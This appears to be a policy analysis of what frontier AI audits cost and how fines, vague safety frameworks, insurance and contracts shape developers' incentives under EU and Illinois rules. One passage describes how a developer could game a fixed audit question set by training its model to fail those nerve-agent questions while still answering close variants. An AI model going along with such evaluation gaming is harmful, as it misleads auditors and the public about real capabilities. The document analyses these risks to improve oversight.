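The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives a detailed estimate of what general-purpose model developers would spend to comply, but it predates the final AI Act. It covers Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version then under negotiation. The think tank assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months to test a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's current threshold. Three would work on operations and law at €200,000 a year, and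 two would be expert testers at about €425,000 a year. It also assumed that the work would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in computing power.

| | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External tests | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | About €824,000 | About €1.4 million |
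| Share of the investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The Future Society called these calculations "back-of-the-envelope" and used them to argue for stricter rules. It counted only work that developers weren't already doing. Nonprofits and academics did most external testing at the time, so The Future Society had to guess what a mature market would charge. The EU's Code of Practice also asks for more than the table covers, such as outside evaluation for each systemic risk and regular updates to the model report. A signatory's real costs are therefore probably higher.

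The Code gives no cost figure and says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The same article cites an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year for a "high-risk" AI system. High-risk systems are a separate category in the Act that covers uses such as hiring, but the amounts are of a similar size.

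Advance estimates like these can be far too low. The European Commission expected the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest technology companies, to cost them about €10 million a year in total, according to Truth on the Market's *The Digital Markets Act as an EU Digital Tax* (2025). *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies*, from the trade association CCIA, puts the actual cost to American companies at about $1 billion a year. CCIA asked Illinois's governor to veto SB 315, so it has reason to choose a high figure, but even a tenth of that figure would be well above the forecast.

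CCIA estimates that the Digital Services Act (DSA) costs American companies $750 million a year. Its *EU Digital Regulations are Costing U.S. Tech Firms Billions Annually* (2025) estimates that all EU digital rules cost the five largest American companies an average of $430 million each per year. These figures cover all compliance work, so they are a poor guide to the price of an audit.

ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that is critical of these laws, objects that the Commission's forecasts count only direct costs. It expects the effects on how companies invest and compete to be larger. It may be right, but those effects are harder to measure than direct costs. The estimates above also leave out the benefits of preventing harm.

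### What outside checks cost

Platforms pay for their own DSA audits, as EUR-Lex notes, and they also pay the Commission a fee for supervising them. These supervisory fees totaled €54.8 million for 2025, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), or about €2.3 million for each of the 24 services designated at the end of that year. The report doesn't cover what platforms paid their auditors.

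In 2025 the Commission spent €42.6 million on this supervision, including the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff. That is almost six people per service, compared with about four per company if the AI Office's safety unit divided its staff equally among the most advanced developers. The Commission charged providers €58.2 million the year before, and no provider's fee may exceed 0.05% of its worldwide profit, according to Euronews (2025).

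Companies may resist even charges they can easily afford. At the end of March 2026, eleven court cases over the fees were under way, including ones about Google Search, Facebook, TikTok and Amazon's store. Illinois will also charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering its law, according to Latham & Watkins.

No frontier developer has yet bought an audit under the Illinois law, so there is no market price. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest of their four assurance levels, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the two highest. Automation could make audits cheaper, but auditors might spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow.

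Staffing gives a rough check on these figures. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI involves six people for four months, or two person-years if all are full-time. Suppose each person-year costs $600,000, half for salary and half for overheads, computing and profit. A light Illinois audit that took one person-year would cost $600,000, one the size of Apollo's would cost $1.2 million, and a thorough one that took five person-years would cost $3 million. A shortage of auditors could push the price above this range, and competition on price could push it below, as in Gujarat.

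The table compares these estimates with the $500 million in revenue at which the Illinois audit duty begins, and with the revenue of a much larger company. It converts euros at $1.15.

| Cost | Estimate | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and documenting one model (The Future Society) | $1.6 million | 0.3% | 0.008% |
| Audit at the lowest assurance level (Brundage and colleagues) | $300,000–600,000 | 0.06–0.12% | 0.0015–0.003% |
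| Audit at the second level (Brundage and colleagues) | $1 million or more | 0.2% or more | 0.005% or more |
| Illinois audit, from the staffing assumptions above | $600,000–3 million | 0.12–0.6% | 0.003–0.015% |
| Audit at the two highest levels, if "several million" means $5 million | $5 million a year | 1% | 0.025% |

The $3 million cost of an audit is a weak argument against mandatory audits of the largest developers. A developer with $500 million in revenue may be losing money, but the Illinois law applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Future Society estimated that building one such model took an investment of about €2 billion. Even if chips have since become much cheaper, a company that can raise that kind of money can pay for an audit.

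### Costs that don't appear on an invoice

Answering auditors' questions takes time that employees could spend making models safer. An industry submission on the Code, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected to reporting every six months on whether a company had followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate, arguing that this would "divert AI safety engineering and research resources" to redundant paperwork. The complaint is partly justified, because only a few employees can explain how a company tests for dangerous capabilities, and every evaluator, auditor and regulator will want to speak to them. The final Code requires the assessment only once a year.

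Delay could cost much more than the audit. The Code treats 20 business days, or four weeks, as an appropriate period for most outside testing. If a new model would raise a company's $20 billion annual revenue by 10%, releasing it four weeks late would cost about $154 million in sales. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the loss would be about $3.8 million, which is still more than the highest estimate for an Illinois audit.

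Outside testing delays a release only if the model would otherwise be ready. A company that lets outsiders test a model while its own staff are still testing it may lose no time. The Illinois audit covers what a company has already done, so it shouldn't delay releases either.

Giving outside auditors access also creates security risks. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the "clean rooms" that companies use during mergers, where a separate team examines secrets without passing them on. Privacy and export laws may restrict who can see some data, and a developer may worry that an auditor who also works for a rival will share the developer's ideas. Technology could eventually reduce these risks. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side revealing its secrets, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial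 use.

Duplicated work is a smaller problem so far, at least within the United States. Latham & Watkins expects that, apart from the audit, Illinois will require only modest changes from developers that already comply in California and New York. Where deadlines differ, a company can follow the shortest one everywhere. The cost would rise if several states required audits with different criteria, because a company might have to answer similar questions from several auditors.

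#### Smaller developers

Many compliance costs are the same for companies of any size, so they take up a larger share of a small company's budget. The Future Society estimates that compliance takes a share of investment about 19 times larger for the smaller model it compares than for the larger one. Illinois avoids this problem by exempting developers with $500 million or less in revenue from the audit. A company that first exceeds that threshold after the audit requirement takes effect has 90 days to hire an auditor.

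Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. Brundage and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence as a developer that doesn't prioritise selling to businesses or even releasing its models. A company like that could train a very dangerous model and still earn too little for Illinois to require an audit.

In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage makes a similar criticism of the EU's lenient rules for small businesses and open-source developers. He objects to the idea that someone could publish a model that endangers the whole EU without employing anyone to attack it in tests. A company offering the same model through its own servers would have to do more, even though it could withdraw the model if something went wrong. A state could avoid both problems by requiring audits of every developer above the computing threshold and subsidising the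 small ones.

### When a false statement pays

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover tells its customers and the AI Office that a safeguard is active for all users. It knows this is false, and the claim earns it an extra $60 million in profit. The maximum EU fine is 3% of turnover, or $600 million. If *p* is the chance that the Commission imposes that fine, the expected fine is *p* × $600 million, which exceeds the $60 million gain only if *p* is above 10%.

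For the maximum fine to deter the company, the chance of detection must therefore exceed 10%, even if the Commission imposes that fine on every company it catches lying. If the Commission proved its case and imposed the maximum in only half of the cases it detected, the chance of detection would have to exceed 20%.

In Illinois, even if the state caught every false statement and always imposed the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation, the company would still be $57 million better off.

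| What the company would lose | Amount | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum EU fine | $600 million | Above 10% |
| EU fine at a quarter of the maximum | $150 million | Above 40% |
| Illinois penalty for a later violation | $3 million | Even 100% isn't enough |
| The same Illinois penalty and the $60 million gain | $63 million | Above about 95% |

The example leaves out several things that could make lying less attractive. A court might count repeated statements as separate violations, though Illinois would need to fine 21 of them at the maximum for the total to exceed the gain from lying. Customers might leave or sue. Other states might seek the company's profits, as California is doing in its case against OpenAI. But regulators often impose less than the maximum, and a manager who expects to leave the company before a fine arrives may not care how large it is.

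An audit raises the chance that a lie is detected, and the fine determines how much the company loses if it is. If an audit raised the chance of detection from 5% to 30%, the expected EU fine would rise from $30 million to $180 million, and the lie would no longer be profitable. The expected Illinois penalty would rise from $150,000 to $900,000, which would hardly matter to a company of this size.

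Illinois requires an independent audit but has small penalties. The EU has no mandatory compliance audit, but its officials can read the published Illinois report. If the auditor exposed a false claim, the company could face an EU fine 200 times larger than the Illinois penalty.

This reasoning applies to deliberate lies. When Alder's engineer forgot to turn the vaccine company's filter back on, nobody weighed a gain against a fine, so a larger fine might not have helped, though an audit could still have found the mistake.

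Large fines can also do harm if they discourage staff from writing down bad news. Brundage and colleagues describe laws under which a company gets a lower penalty, or none, if it finds a violation through regular audits, reports it promptly and fixes it. A similar rule for frontier AI would give companies a reason to look for their own mistakes, provided it excluded companies that had acted in bad faith.

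### Why a company might write a vague framework

California, New York and Illinois can penalize developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, which makes precise promises risky. Alder promised to test every model before release, so it faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a test that was four days late. It would not have broken its framework if it had promised only to test models "at appropriate points".

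Some of the California cases fit this incentive to write vague frameworks. xAI's critics could easily show that it had exceeded a numerical limit, while OpenAI could argue about an ambiguous rule. Anthropic put much less in its legally binding framework than in its voluntary one. But companies also wrote vague frameworks before any law made them binding, so the law can't be the only cause. They may not have known which tests they would need for models that didn't yet exist.

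An audit that checks only compliance could lead companies to make even vaguer commitments. It increases the chance that someone will notice a broken promise, but only if the promise is clear enough to break, so a company's lawyers would have even more reason to remove dates and numbers before the first audit. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could confirm this claim and learn almost nothing.

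Audits can also make vague rules more specific, because an auditor has to turn them into something it can check. Facebook's DSA audit, for example, revealed what Meta meant by "timely", and Holznagel considers this kind of disclosure useful. Alder's auditor could ask what "at appropriate points" means and put the answer in its report. If the company had no definition, the auditor could recommend that it write one.

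The Illinois Act also makes precise promises a little safer, because a company with strict rules may get a good report despite a small mistake, although it could still face a penalty. A compliance audit probably encourages companies to write vague frameworks, then reduces that vagueness somewhat once an auditor starts asking questions. The law would have to deal directly with the incentive to write vague frameworks.

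#### Minimum content

Legislators could specify what every framework must contain, such as a measurable limit for each major risk, a deadline for each test and the job title of the person who can stop a launch. The EU's Code already requires measurable risk tiers, and New York's new office might be able to add similar requirements.

The industry submission warns that detailed rules can lock in methods that soon go out of date. This is a good objection to a law that names a particular test or, as the second draft of the Code did, asks companies to commit a set percentage of engineering hours. It is weaker against a law that lets the company choose the test but requires it to say in advance which result would stop a release.

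Minimum content wouldn't solve the problem of Birch's limit of 95. That limit is measurable, and Birch's framework could meet every requirement above.

#### Outside judgement

Someone other than Birch has to decide whether its limit of 95 is too high. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare companies with good practice across the industry as well as with their own promises. An auditor could then report that other developers set their limits at around 20. The comparison would at least embarrass Birch, but it wouldn't help if every developer had a weak limit.

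Brundage and colleagues also mention a proposal in which governments would set a maximum level of risk for companies, and private bodies would find efficient ways to keep them below it. This would give auditors a standard that the company hadn't written, but governments would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which they have mostly avoided. A sensible first step would be to set limits only for the few capabilities that nearly everyone considers dangerous, such as detailed help with nerve agents.

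### Box-ticking and false reassurance

Better criteria can still fail if companies aim to meet them and forget their purpose. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people treat it as a target. If every auditor used the same 100 questions about nerve agents, a developer could train its model to fail those questions. The model would then score lower but might still answer a slightly different question.

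Auditors can guard against this by keeping some questions secret, changing them often and following up problems outside the original plan. But giving auditors more freedom also lets companies look for one whose methods suit them. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would be a useful experiment before 2028. If two firms examined Alder's records and disagreed about whether the late test was material, Illinois would know that it needed clearer standards.

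A poor audit can do more harm than no audit, because people tend to believe auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite research across several industries in which audits made companies' claims more credible, and polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to both companies' own assessments and direct government testing. These findings support audits only if the audits are trustworthy. A hospital that would have tested Birch's model itself might skip the test after reading that Birch had "substantially complied".

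Careful companies can also suffer when an assurance system fails. Contaminated Chinese baby formula put thousands of babies in hospital in 2008, and Brundage and colleagues write that consumers distrusted Chinese milk products for at least a decade afterwards.

The simplest protection is to state the limits of an audit prominently. The first page of Birch's report could say that the auditor checked whether the company followed its own rules, didn't test the model, and formed no opinion on whether those rules were safe. The Illinois Act requires a description of the method but not such a warning. The company writes the public summary, so it could put the good news first and mention the limits only in the full report.

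### Insurance and government contracts

Customers and insurers could give developers a reason to want a demanding audit. An insurer that can't tell a careful developer from a careless one has to charge both a similar price or cover neither. Reliable audit reports would let it offer the careful one a lower premium. If Alder saved $5 million a year on insurance, even a $3 million audit would pay for itself.

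Brundage and colleagues compare this with the early market for cyber insurance, which struggled until insurers had standard security assessments to rely on. For AI, some insurers have begun to exclude harms caused by AI, and others have started to sell special policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' requests for exclusions quickly, so that businesses know which risks they still have to cover. (Two of the co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company.)

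Insurance is likely to work best for ordinary losses, such as a model that deletes a customer's data. Insurers can estimate how often these happen and what they cost. They have no comparable record for a model that helps somebody start a pandemic, and the damage could exceed what they could pay.

Governments could also require the companies they buy AI from to be audited. Brundage and colleagues recommend particularly strict requirements for health and defence, and suggest that the contract specify the risks an audit must cover and the assurance level it must provide. A contract worth $100 million a year would give a developer a much stronger reason to fix problems than a $3 million penalty. Officials could introduce the requirements gradually, starting with the most sensitive uses, while the supply of auditors grows.

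These rewards could give companies more reason to choose lenient auditors, since they may need a good report to win a contract. A government buyer could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor itself. Brundage and colleagues are especially wary of offering developers broad protection from lawsuits in return for "shallow audits by unqualified auditors", which they think would leave almost everyone worse off.
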